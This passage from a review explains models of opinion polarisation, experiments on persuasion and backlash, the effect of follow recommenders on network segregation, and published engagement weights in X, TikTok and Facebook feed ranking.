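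### Reinforcement among the like-minded

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, let influence add up. Their opinion scale has 0 as neutral and no end in either direction, and each person's opinion changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = −x_i + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(α x_j).

The first term returns a person's opinion to neutral if they have no contact with others. A_ij(t) is 1 while person i hears from person j and 0 otherwise. The function tanh converts j's opinion into a push on i, between −1 and 1, towards j's side, and K scales all the pushes. The parameter α ("controversialness" in the paper) sets how strongly people with moderate opinions push others.

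If K and α are both 3, two people who start at 0.5 and are in constant contact drive each other to about 3, six times as far from neutral. Two people on opposite sides pull each other towards the middle.

Whether a population becomes extreme depends mainly on K and α. Near neutral, the social push is roughly proportional to people's opinions, so it either loses to the pull back to 0 or overcomes it. The critical value is approximately

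α_c = 1 / ((1 + q) K m a),

where a is the average chance that a person is active at a given moment, m is how many others an active person contacts, and q is the chance that influence also runs the other way. At the paper's main settings, with K at 3, this comes to about 0.54.

In simulations of 1,000 people whose opinions started between −1 and 1, everyone ended up neutral when α was 0.05. When α was 3, opinions moved far outside the initial range. The whole population ended up on one side if people chose contacts at random, but two opposing camps formed if they strongly preferred contacts with similar opinions. Baumann and colleagues note that this preference can reflect either users' own choices or a platform's algorithms.

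In this model, the ranker therefore mostly affects whether people move to the same extreme or split into two opposing camps. At moderate levels of preference, one camp eventually absorbs the other. But the time this takes grows at least exponentially with the strength of the preference, so the two camps can outlast any practical simulation.

Baumann and colleagues compared the model with Twitter debates on gun control, Obamacare and abortion. In both the model and the data, more active users held more extreme opinions, and users' opinions resembled those of the people they followed. This is weak support for reinforcement, because extreme views may make people more active rather than the reverse, and people may follow others who already agree with them.

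### Repulsion from opponents

*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes repulsion as one of the simplest mechanisms that produce stable polarisation. In a classic model by Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard, people move towards opinions near their own, ignore those somewhat further off and move away from any beyond that. Polarisation is strongest when the range of opinions people accept and the range they ignore are both narrow.

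Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, use a smooth version of the rule. A reader at x who sees a post at y, a distance d away, moves to

x + a (1 − g d)(y − x),

where a is the persuasiveness of the post and g is how quickly influence weakens with distance. If g is above 1, influence turns negative beyond a distance of 1/g. With a at 0.5 and g at 2, a reader at 0.6 who sees a post at 0.3 moves towards it, to 0.54. If the post is at 0, the reader moves away from it, to 0.66.

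Repulsion can reverse the effect of a filter bubble. Keijzer and colleagues simulated 50 people who each heard only from those with the most similar opinions, and varied how many people each one heard from. When people heard from about 80 per cent of the population, they reached consensus if only large differences of opinion repelled them, but split into two camps at opposite extremes if smaller differences did too. In small bubbles, this threshold mattered much less, because people rarely heard an opinion different enough to repel them. A platform that showed people more opposing posts could therefore unite a population or divide it, depending on how readers react to disagreement.

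### Does opposing evidence backfire?

The 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper is the best-known evidence for strong bias. College students who supported or opposed the death penalty read evidence that it deters crime and evidence that it does not, and both groups reported becoming more extreme. Under the rule of Dandekar and colleagues, both groups become more extreme only if b is above 1, and they would then polarise whatever a recommender did.

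All the students saw the same mixture of evidence, so the experiment can't show whether other evidence would have affected them differently. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated it with 686 online participants and added other combinations of reports. Each participant read two reports that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, two that were inconclusive, or a mixture.

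Mixed evidence did not make supporters and opponents of the death penalty diverge. Compared with two inconclusive reports, it raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, though the change was statistically significant only among opponents. Two reports in favour of deterrence, compared with two against, raised the belief by about one point in both groups. Support for the death penalty moved less. With the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, it rose by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents in the same comparison.

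Guess and Coppock ran two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage. For the gun control study, they surveyed a representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Most effects were close to zero, but evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. These are group averages, so they don't rule out backlash in some individuals.

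In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) concludes from many such experiments that people on opposing sides respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they remain as far apart as before. This counts against a b above 1 but is compatible with a b of exactly 1, since the same evidence then multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The experiments didn't estimate b, so they don't establish that it is 1.

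### Do opponents repel?

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested repulsion more directly. In the first experiment, 89 Dutch students gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion and then answered again. On average, the further away the other opinion was, the further they moved towards it.

A second experiment, with 100 students, tried to make participants dislike the other person, for example by revealing that this person had acted selfishly in a game. Opinions moved away from the other person's in 8.7 per cent of these encounters, compared with 7.4 per cent of ordinary ones, a difference that chance could explain. But the manipulation was fairly weak, lowering the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100, still above neutral. The students also knew nothing about each other's political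 or social groups, and Takács and colleagues acknowledge that group identity may be what triggers repulsion.

Experiments disagree about the effect of very distant opinions. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) cites studies in which people changed their opinions most when the opinion they encountered was moderately distant from their own, and less when it was further away. That pattern resembles the soft ranker or bounded confidence more than repulsion, because influence weakens without changing direction. But Takács and colleagues found that people were no more likely to ignore very distant opinions than moderately distant ones, which counts against a sharp cutoff.

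To look for repulsion among Facebook users, Keijzer and colleagues recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through advertisements and showed them posts arguing for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. Readers generally moved towards the posts, but by a smaller share of the distance when the disagreement was greater. The estimates imply that repulsion begins when opinions are about 80 per cent of the scale apart. The evidence for this is weak, since a model that ignored distance fitted the data about equally well.

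The wording of the posts also helped explain how readers' opinions changed. The estimates imply that strongly right-wing readers moved away from arguments about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, even when they largely agreed with the position. In a follow-up a week later, the wording no longer helped explain people's opinions. In a second study, 272 people read posts written by earlier participants, and their opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing.

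When Keijzer and colleagues put the first study's estimates into their simulation, wider exposure reduced polarisation because repulsion was too rare to matter. The simulation started with opinions spread at random across the scale, so only about 4 per cent of pairs were more than 80 per cent of the scale apart. If people were already gathered near the two ends, most encounters between the camps would cross that threshold, so the result may not apply.

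In a 2018 field experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the opposing political side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats could have been due to chance.

These results may conflict because the experiments showed people different kinds of material. Guess and Coppock presented arguments and data, and Takács and colleagues presented anonymous opinions. Bail's participants saw messages from prominent voices on the other side, so they reacted to the messengers as well as the arguments. Guess and Coppock distinguish their findings from studies in which party cues move opposing partisans in opposite directions. People might accept an opposing argument from a neutral source but reject the same argument from a political opponent.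 If so, a model based only on the distance between opinions leaves out the main cause of repulsion.

### When each side sees only its own arguments

Under parallel persuasion, everyone moves in the direction of the arguments they see, so feeds that show each side only its own arguments can drive the sides apart. Coppock suggests that unequal exposure to arguments is one of the two most likely reasons why groups disagree in the first place, along with cues from the groups people belong to.

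The minimum wage experiment shows how large this effect can be. Its 1,169 participants watched two short videos and then named the federal minimum wage they preferred. Among people who already favoured a high minimum wage, those who saw two videos in favour of an increase preferred a wage $1.40 higher than those who saw one video from each side. Among people who favoured a low one, those who saw two videos against an increase preferred a wage $0.70 lower than those who saw one from each side. The gap between the groups was about $5 when both saw one video from each side. Showing each group only its own side would widen that gap by roughly $2, and showing each only the opposing side would narrow it by a similar amount.

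This supports part of the reinforcement model, since people who already held a view moved further in its direction after hearing more arguments for it. But supporters of the death penalty hardly changed their position after reading favourable reports, perhaps because many were already near the top of the scale. The minimum wage figures also come from a single sitting, and some videos mentioned specific wages that viewers may have repeated.

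It is less clear whether such changes accumulate. In the models, a contact who repeats the same opinion has as much influence in the hundredth round as in the first. Takács and colleagues found that a second exposure to the same person moved opinions far less than the first, even though the second often included a persuasive message. If a feed keeps repeating familiar arguments, its users' opinions may stop shifting well before they reach the extremes that these models predict, though new arguments for the same side could move them further.

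## Recommendations that change who follows whom

Recommenders can change whom people follow as well as which posts they see. Account suggestions change follows directly. A ranked feed does so indirectly, when people follow a stranger whose post appeared in it or unfollow someone whose post annoyed them. If the platform later goes back to showing every post from followed accounts, newest first, ranking no longer selects the posts, but the changes in who follows whom remain and still affect what people see.

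### Links that outlast the ranking

In a hypothetical network of two equal groups, everyone follows 40 accounts, 36 in their own group and four in the other, so h is 0.8. While a recommender is running, each person replaces three of the four accounts from the other group with accounts from their own. This changes only three of each person's 40 follows but raises h to 0.95. The platform then switches the recommender off.

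| | Original links (h = 0.8) | Rewired links (h = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to halve the gap | 3 | 14 |
| Rounds to cut it to 1 per cent | 21 | 90 |
| Lasting gap if people keep 10 per cent of their weight on initial views | 36% | 69% |

Under pure averaging, the two groups still reach agreement, but they take more than four times as long. If people hold on to their initial views, the extra division lasts as long as the new links do.

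An experiment that turns a recommender off therefore misses part of its effect. This matters in practice, since a field experiment on X, described later, found that new follows persist.

### Persuasion against unfollowing

In the example, all the rewiring happens before the averaging. In practice, opinions and links change together, and the result depends on which changes faster. Start again with h at 0.8, so that a share c = 0.1 of each person's links goes to the other group. After every round of averaging, people now replace a fraction u of their remaining cross-group follows with accounts from their own side. Each round of persuasion is weaker than the last, and the gap settles at roughly

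lasting gap ≈ exp(−2c/u) × gap(0).

If people replace 1 per cent of these follows each round, the groups agree almost completely before they stop following each other. At 10 per cent a round, about 12 per cent of the gap remains permanently, and at 50 per cent, about 65 per cent does. Nobody in this example rejects distant opinions or holds on to an initial view, so unfollowing alone can prevent consensus.

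*Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (Holme and Newman, 2006) studies a similar race in which opinions are categories, such as religions, so people can convert but not compromise. At each step, a randomly chosen person either moves one of their links to a random person who shares their opinion, with probability φ, or adopts the opinion of a random contact. Both moves reduce disagreement between contacts, so the network always ends up as separate communities, each with a single opinion.

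The number and size of these communities depend on φ. One set of simulations started with 3,200 people, each with four contacts, and about ten people per opinion. If people only rewire, each opinion keeps its original holders. If they only convert, one opinion spreads to nearly everyone connected by the initial links. The outcome switches at a φ of about 0.458. In a large population, one community holds a substantial share below that value, while every community is a tiny fraction of the population above it. Near the threshold, a small change in how readily people drop contacts can therefore determine whether such a large community forms.

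*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) models opinion change and unfollowing on a social media feed. Its main simulations have 100 users, 400 follow links and opinions between −1 and 1. At each step, one user sees the ten latest posts from the accounts they follow and moves their opinion a fraction μ of the way towards the average of the posted opinions that are less than 0.4 from their own. The user then posts their own opinion or reposts one from within that range. With probability q, they also unfollow someone whose post was outside that range and follow somebody else.

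Persuasion alone never changes who follows whom, though opinions may split into camps after a long time. Like-minded users slowly gather through unfollowing alone, even though nobody changes their mind. Separate camps appeared about ten times sooner when persuasion and unfollowing were both fairly strong than when either was weak.

Sasahara and colleagues also varied how users replaced an account they had unfollowed. In some simulations users chose the replacement at random, in others they chose someone whose post had been reposted, and in others they followed a recommender's suggestion of someone who had recently posted something they agreed with. The number of camps at the end was similar in all three cases, but the camps formed more than twice as fast with the recommender. In this model, the recommender therefore speeds up a division that selective unfollowing would produce anyway.

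To check the model, they fitted it to retweets about US politics from the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. The simulated network resembled the real one in its share of closed triangles (three users who are all linked to each other) and in the distribution of distances between users' opinions, which had two peaks. It also matched the real level of segregation, but only because they stopped the simulation when it reached that level. If they had let it run, the model would have removed every link between users who disagreed, whereas the real network still had some.

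### Recommending friends of friends

Users unfollow opponents because of their opinions, but platforms also suggest people who share contacts with a user, which requires no knowledge of anyone's views. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) asked whether such suggestions alone could divide a population.

In one model, the recommender favours pairs of people who share many contacts. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) generalises this rule. It sets the probability of recommending a candidate who shares n contacts with the user roughly proportional to n^η. Recommendations are random when η is 0, and when η is 3, someone with four shared contacts is 64 times as likely to be recommended as someone with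 one. The user always accepts the recommendation and drops an existing contact at random.

Dantas Franco and colleagues simulate opinions with a version of the reinforcement rule of Baumann and colleagues, in which like-minded contacts push one another away from neutral. They chose settings under which everyone in a connected network ends up on the same side if the links are fixed or change at random. Any lasting division in their simulations therefore comes from the recommender.

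Santos and colleagues found that recommending people who share contacts with a user produces networks in which opinions readily polarise, and they call the result "inadvertent echo chambers". A summary from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study attributes the polarisation to tight-knit communities that can sustain diverging opinions in isolation. Communities become isolated because people in different ones usually share few contacts. When someone happens to drop a contact in another community, the replacement will probably come from their own, so links between communities disappear faster than new ones form.

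This seems to contradict the simulations by Bhalla and colleagues, where such suggestions had little effect unless people also dropped contacts they disagreed with. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models update opinions. If users are anchored to their initial views, separating them can only return them to those views, whereas under reinforcement, two communities that lose touch can drift to opposite extremes from almost the same starting point.

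Dantas Franco and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of recommendation, by shared contacts and by similarity of opinion. Either kind divided the population if it was strong enough. Recommendation by opinion produced two camps of about equal size, while recommendation by shared contacts required a steeper preference and produced one large majority and many small opposing communities.

Recommending by a mixture of opinion similarity and shared contacts did better than strong recommendation by opinion alone. When opinion similarity had between half and three quarters of the weight and the preference for shared contacts was weak, the network stayed connected and people on both sides held more moderate views. Dantas Franco and colleagues attribute this to the shared contacts. But the best results came with η below 0.4, which is close to choosing at random, so some of the benefit may come from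 adding random links.

Many recommenders use both criteria at once. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) simulated 100 people with two possible opinions who either copy a contact's opinion or rewire a link to someone who shares their own. When the new contact could be anyone with the same opinion, frequent rewiring split the population into two halves. When the new contact also had to be a friend of a friend, the network broke into many small groups and isolated individuals. If the initial network was already highly clustered, the typical group held about 8 per cent of the population. This kind of recommendation can never reconnect people who have lost all their contacts, because they have no friends in common with anyone.

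### The network a recommender starts from

In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) varied the initial network as well as the recommender. They generated networks of 400 users, divided into communities, with about 5,500 follow links. One setting controls how often users hold their community's typical opinion instead of a random one, and another controls how many links stay inside communities.

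Three of the four recommenders use only the network. One compares users' contacts, and the other two, personalised PageRank and SALSA, follow chains of links to find people further away. The fourth favours users with similar opinions. Each accepted recommendation replaces a random existing follow. The recommender stops about halfway through the run, and opinions continue to change on the resulting network. Cinus and colleagues compared 500 such runs with runs in which no links changed. They made this comparison under each of two rules for how opinions change, one based on bounded confidence and one in which users share evidence about a factual question.

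Cinus and colleagues measured echo chambers by the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the people they follow. All four recommenders raised this correlation when most users shared their community's opinion and many links still ran between communities. In such a network, users have many like-minded people nearby, most of whom they don't yet follow, so a recommender can suggest them. The three network-based recommenders had little effect, or slightly reduced the correlation, when opinions had little to do with communities. They also could raise it only slightly when the communities were already separate. Cinus and colleagues conclude that people recommenders strengthen echo chambers only where like-minded links already predominate.

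One important exception was the recommender that matched users by opinion, which raised the correlation overall, whatever the initial network. Another was that, from almost every starting point, personalised PageRank and SALSA increased a second measure, the difficulty of crossing from one side of the network to the other. A recommender can therefore separate two sides of a network without making people's immediate contacts more like-minded.

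The effects on echo chambers were also small. Cinus and colleagues give exact figures for four initial networks. In the most favourable of these, personalised PageRank raised the correlation by 0.08 under bounded confidence and 0.02 under the evidence rule. When users preferred to drop people they disagreed with, rather than someone at random, the increases were 0.76 and 0.42. Selective unfollowing raised the correlation substantially even where opinions were initially mostly unrelated to communities.

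In a further test, replacing a small share of PageRank's suggestions with people of different opinions reversed its effect, provided users accepted these suggestions. Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021), in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, let real Twitter networks evolve under several recommenders while opinions followed DeGroot's rule. They also found mixed effects, with some recommenders increasing polarisation and others reducing it.

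### Recommending the closest opinions

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, combine agreement ranking with changing links. Their model has 500 users with random opinions between −1 and 1, each following 15 others on average. In every step, users see the latest posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts from accounts they don't. Three things then happen:

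- Users move a fraction α of the way towards the average of all the posts less than 0.45 from their own opinion, and ignore the rest.
- With probability q, a user unfollows someone whose post was too far away and follows the author of an acceptable recommended post.
- With probability p, a user reposts an acceptable post. Otherwise they post their own opinion.

For example, someone at 0.1 who sees posts at 0.3, 0.5 and −0.6 ignores the last one. With α at 0.1, they move a tenth of the way towards 0.4, the average of the other two, which takes them to 0.13. They may then unfollow the author of the post at −0.6.

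The opinion-based recommender picks the ten recent posts closest to the user's opinion. A link-based recommender picks recent posts by the people who share the most contacts with the user, and a random recommender serves as a baseline. None of them reorders or hides posts from followed accounts, so ranking by agreement affects only the recommended part of the feed.

By a rough calculation, a user in the middle of the scale starts with about seven of their 15 followed accounts within tolerance. The opinion-based recommender adds ten posts, all within about 0.02 of the user's own opinion because 500 people share the scale. These posts barely change the user's opinion but count in the average, so the user moves only about 40 per cent as far as they would without them. The recommender therefore slows persuasion, while users keep unfollowing accounts at the usual rate and each new account they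 follow has almost the same opinion as their own.

Zhao and colleagues measure segregation as the share of followed accounts whose opinions are within 0.45 of the user's, rescaled in the same way as Coleman's homophily index. The starting share of about 40 per cent counts as 0, and a share of 70 per cent would count as about 0.5. They measure polarisation from the distances between all pairs of users, scaled so that a random population scores 0 and a completely split one scores 1. A separate index makes the same comparison for linked pairs only, to measure how uniform the opinions around each user are.

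As a population divides, opinions may polarise first, while many links still connect the two camps, or the network may segregate first, as people sort their contacts by opinion, with views moving further apart afterwards. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these orders by plotting segregation against polarisation and measuring the area under the path. For a run that ends in two camps, the area is near 1 if segregation came first and near 0 if polarisation did.

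Whether polarisation or segregation comes first depends mainly on how fast opinions move (α) compared with how often people change links (q). In two runs with random recommendations and q at 0.025, polarisation came first when α was 0.05 and segregation came first when α was 0.005. When opinions move fast, they split into camps before people have changed many links, whereas slower movement gives people time to link to others who agree with them before the split.

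The main experiment compared the opinion-based and link-based recommenders under 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. When persuasion and rewiring were about equally fast, the opinion-based recommender made segregation more likely to come first, with people's surroundings becoming uniform well before the population as a whole had divided. A study that measured only opinions at that stage would find little change and miss the echo chambers visible in people's exposure.

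The opinion-based recommender was not always the more divisive one. In some populations where persuasion was much faster than rewiring, it made polarisation more likely to come first. Populations that ended in consensus tended to polarise less beforehand if they had the opinion-based recommender.

Among runs in which segregation came first, nearly all of those without reposting ended in consensus, but a substantial proportion of those with it ended in separate camps. Reposting also increased the number of unfollowings in these runs by 34 per cent and made them happen later on average. Reposts can break up friendships because they carry opinions beyond the author's own followers. For example, a reader with an opinion of 0.1 might follow a friend at 0.4, who reposts a message at 0.7. The friend finds the message acceptable but the reader doesn't, so the reader may unfollow the friend even though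 the friend's own opinion is well within the reader's tolerance.

However, reposting can also unite people. In an example with random recommendations and α and q both at 0.05, the population split into two camps when users never reposted. When users reposted a tenth of the time, the camps gradually moved closer and merged, because a few messages from the other side were enough to draw them together while persuasion was still strong.

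Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms could switch between recommenders as a debate develops, using their measures to decide when. That isn't yet possible with the measure of order, which they can calculate only once a population has stopped changing.

In simulations for *Effect of recommending users and opinions on the network connectivity*, Pandey and Sayama (2024) found that showing users the 20 closest opinions kept the network together in conditions where a feed of users' strongest contacts broke it into communities. Recommending people instead of opinions left it fragmented, even if those people held the most distant views. The 20 opinions came from a pool of only 100, so even the "closest" opinions made up a fifth of everything posted, whereas recommending people changed links without changing opinions. The result fits the general pattern that a network holds together if persuasion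 reaches widely enough before people sort their contacts.

### Assumptions behind the simulations

In nearly all of these models, people have a fixed number of links, so every new follow replaces an old one. This is usually justified on the grounds that attention is limited. But users of real platforms can follow more accounts without dropping any, and opposing accounts then lose only part of their share of the feed. In the example with 40 follows, replacing three opposing accounts raised h from 0.8 to 0.95. To reach 0.95 without dropping any accounts, each person would have to follow 120 more people on their own side.

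The choice of baseline also limits the conclusions. Cinus and colleagues compare a recommender with a network whose links never change, although people without a recommender would still make and drop contacts. Zhao and colleagues left the random recommender out of their main experiment, so their results show how two recommenders differ, but not how much either divides people compared with an unranked feed.

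In the models, the platform or the users also know everyone's exact opinion on a single issue, and most of the simulated populations have only a few hundred members. Cinus and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the same users with and without a recommender at the same time, which makes direct validation difficult. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of the wider literature, finds that studies more often document exposure conditions that might lead to polarisation than actual changes in attitudes.

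The most serious gap is that none of these studies measured the speeds of persuasion and unfollowing among the same real users. These speeds determine whether a population agrees or divides, and in what order, yet Zhao and colleagues had to try values from 0.005 to 1 for both.

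## Whether real feeds rank by agreement

Under agreement ranking, a post gets less attention the further its stance is from the reader's. X and TikTok describe their feeds differently. Both predict how a user will respond to each post and rank posts by a weighted sum of the predictions. Such a feed favours agreement only if people respond more to posts they agree with, and whether they do depends on the kind of response.

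### What X and TikTok score

In the documentation of its code, X explains that a model predicts how likely a user is to take each of a list of actions on a post, such as liking it, replying, following the author or reporting it. The score is

score = Σ w_a P(a),

where P(a) is the predicted probability of action a and w_a is its weight. X published the weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed the main ones. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, went through the December release with the help of an AI model and found that two of those below had changed.

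| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Send in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, replying to anyone else's post and quoting a post each had a weight of 5, and reposting had a weight of 1. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude from the large negative weights that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov notes that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large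 weight to affect the ranking.

X then adjusts the scores. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, repeated posts by one author lose up to three quarters of their score, and a final step gives up some of the total score to add variety. None of the published predictions or adjustments compares a post's stance with the reader's. Agreement can still affect the ranking through the predictions, because the model bases them on the user's past behavior. If someone has mostly liked left-wing posts, the model will presumably predict more likes for them. Nobody outside X can check that the live feed uses the published weights.

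TikTok's formula has a similar form. In December 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified version:

score = P_like V_like + P_comment V_comment + E_playtime V_playtime + P_play V_play.

Here each P is a predicted probability, E_playtime is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok puts on that response. The document is now five years old, and the report did not include the values. In a public explanation from 2020, TikTok described watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest. Viewing time is a poor guide to agreement, because people may watch a video to the end because they agree with it, are appalled by it or want to see how it ends.

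### Likes and angry replies

People mostly like posts they approve of, so a feed that ranked only by predicted likes would come close to ranking by agreement. Replies are more ambiguous, since people reply both to thank a friend and to correct a stranger. Under X's August weights, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of a reply offsets a ten-point drop in the probability of a like. A 0.12-point increase in the probability of "not interested" is enough to cancel that increase in reply probability.

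Suppose a left-wing reader follows two accounts that don't follow the reader back. One posts something the reader agrees with, and the other attacks the left. The probabilities are invented, and the last row assumes that an ordinary reply still had a weight of 5 in December.

| | Post the reader agrees with | Post that angers the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 0% |
| Probability of a reply | 0.4% | 3% |
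| Probability of "not interested" | 0% | 0.12% |
| Score, August weights | 0.070 | 0.098 |
| Score, December weights | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The angering post ranks first in August and second in December, although the reader hasn't changed. Fairly small adjustments to the weights, which X makes every few weeks, can therefore change whether its feed favours agreement.

If the agreeable post came from a mutual follow, the reply weight of 20 would raise its August score to 0.13. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, on the reason for this bonus. Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", and that a 15-fold boost for friends' posts had reduced it by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, and the published code adds 15 to the weight instead of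 multiplying it by 15, so the weight only quadruples, from 5 to 20. Still, people who follow each other are probably more alike than people who don't, so the bonus should bring the feed closer to agreement ranking even though it doesn't use anyone's opinions.

X also labels posts that fish for replies. X says it doesn't count predicted replies towards these posts' scores, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was already active in December.

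Replies used to count for more relative to likes. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes the code Twitter released in 2023 as highly redacted and incomplete, but the release included weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. The ratio of reply weight to like weight was 27 then, 10 in August 2026 and, if the ordinary reply weight was unchanged, about 7 in December. Studies of the feed from 2023 and 2024 may therefore describe a ranker that rewarded arguments more than the present one does.

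In 2017, Facebook started counting every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes when ranking posts, according to internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in 2021. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps, reaching zero in 2020.

### Users' values and the posts X amplifies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X's feed with what its users say they care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active US users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed, which the algorithm ranks, and from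 their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. The researchers then scored the posts on the same 19 values.

Posts from followed accounts reflected users' stated values, but overall those values correlated negatively with the values in posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify. If X ranked by agreement on values, the correlation would be positive. 404 Media reports that X showed users across the political spectrum posts that provoked them, and that this was more true of Democrats than of others.

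Epstein and colleagues traced the mismatch to replies. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values but often replied to content that clashed with those values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, yet they seemed to influence the ranker a good deal. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. That is too broad, because the pattern held for replies but not for likes, which were far more common.

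The study was observational, so it can't establish that the replies caused the amplification. Epstein told 404 Media that the difference between the parties might arise because X carries more right-wing content or because Democrats reply more to posts they disagree with. The study also measured values, which differ from opinions. Two people who both care about security may want opposite gun laws, and a post can match someone's values while arguing against their position. The result is good evidence that X's feed in 2024 was not selecting for what users say they value, but it doesn't measure the distance between opinions that the models use.

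### What a ranked feed adds to a chronological one

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring that distance. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without having to change how they used Twitter. This is close to the counterfactual comparison the models call for, though only for a single moment.

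| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |

The ranker increased the share of tweets from the other side by 45 per cent and the share from the reader's own side by only 4 per cent. In the two-group model, k(d)/k(0), the attention an opposing post gets relative to an agreeable one, was therefore about 1.4, whereas agreement ranking requires a ratio below 1. With tweets that came from neither side excluded and the two sides treated as equal groups, effective homophily fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Under DeGroot updating, such a feed would bring the two sides together faster than a chronological one.

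But people may not move toward the opinion of someone who insults them. Milli and colleagues found that participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side after reading tweets from the ranked feed than after reading the chronological tweets. The survey did not cover their opinions on issues. The ranked feed had lower homophily but seemed more likely to increase affective polarisation, so a model that tracks only the mix of posts would miss what was probably the feed's more important effect.

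For each tweet, the participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed of the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed.

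This happened mostly because the third feed dropped tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but no less towards their opponents. A feed that gave people what they ask for would thus be closer to agreement ranking than one that maximises engagement. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranker, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed satisfied users' stated preferences just as well and no longer reinforced their existing views.

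Proposals to rank by values involve the same trade-off. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to align feeds with chosen values. Epstein warned in the interview with 404 Media that feeds built on users' own values could become "value echo chambers".

Milli and colleagues point out that the Twitter comparison may understate the ranker's total effect on hostility. People may have learned to post what the ranker promotes, and their posts appear in the chronological feed too.

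### Like-minded news on Facebook

Facebook's ranking has favoured agreement, though only slightly in the best-known study. Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, then researchers at Facebook, published that study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, in 2015. They tracked news links through each stage from sharing to clicking, for 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles. They counted a link as cross-cutting if the people who shared it were mostly on the opposite political side from the user.

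About 45 per cent of the links in a random sample of everything shared would have been cross-cutting for liberals, compared with 24 per cent of the links their friends shared. For conservatives, the figures were 40 and 35 per cent. Ranking then made a cross-cutting link less likely to appear than an agreeable one, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Users were also less likely to click on a cross-cutting link they saw than on an agreeable one, by 6 per cent for liberals and 17 per cent for conservatives.

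Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did, but this was true only of conservatives. For liberals, the ranking removed slightly more than their clicking did, and their choice of friends mattered far more than either.

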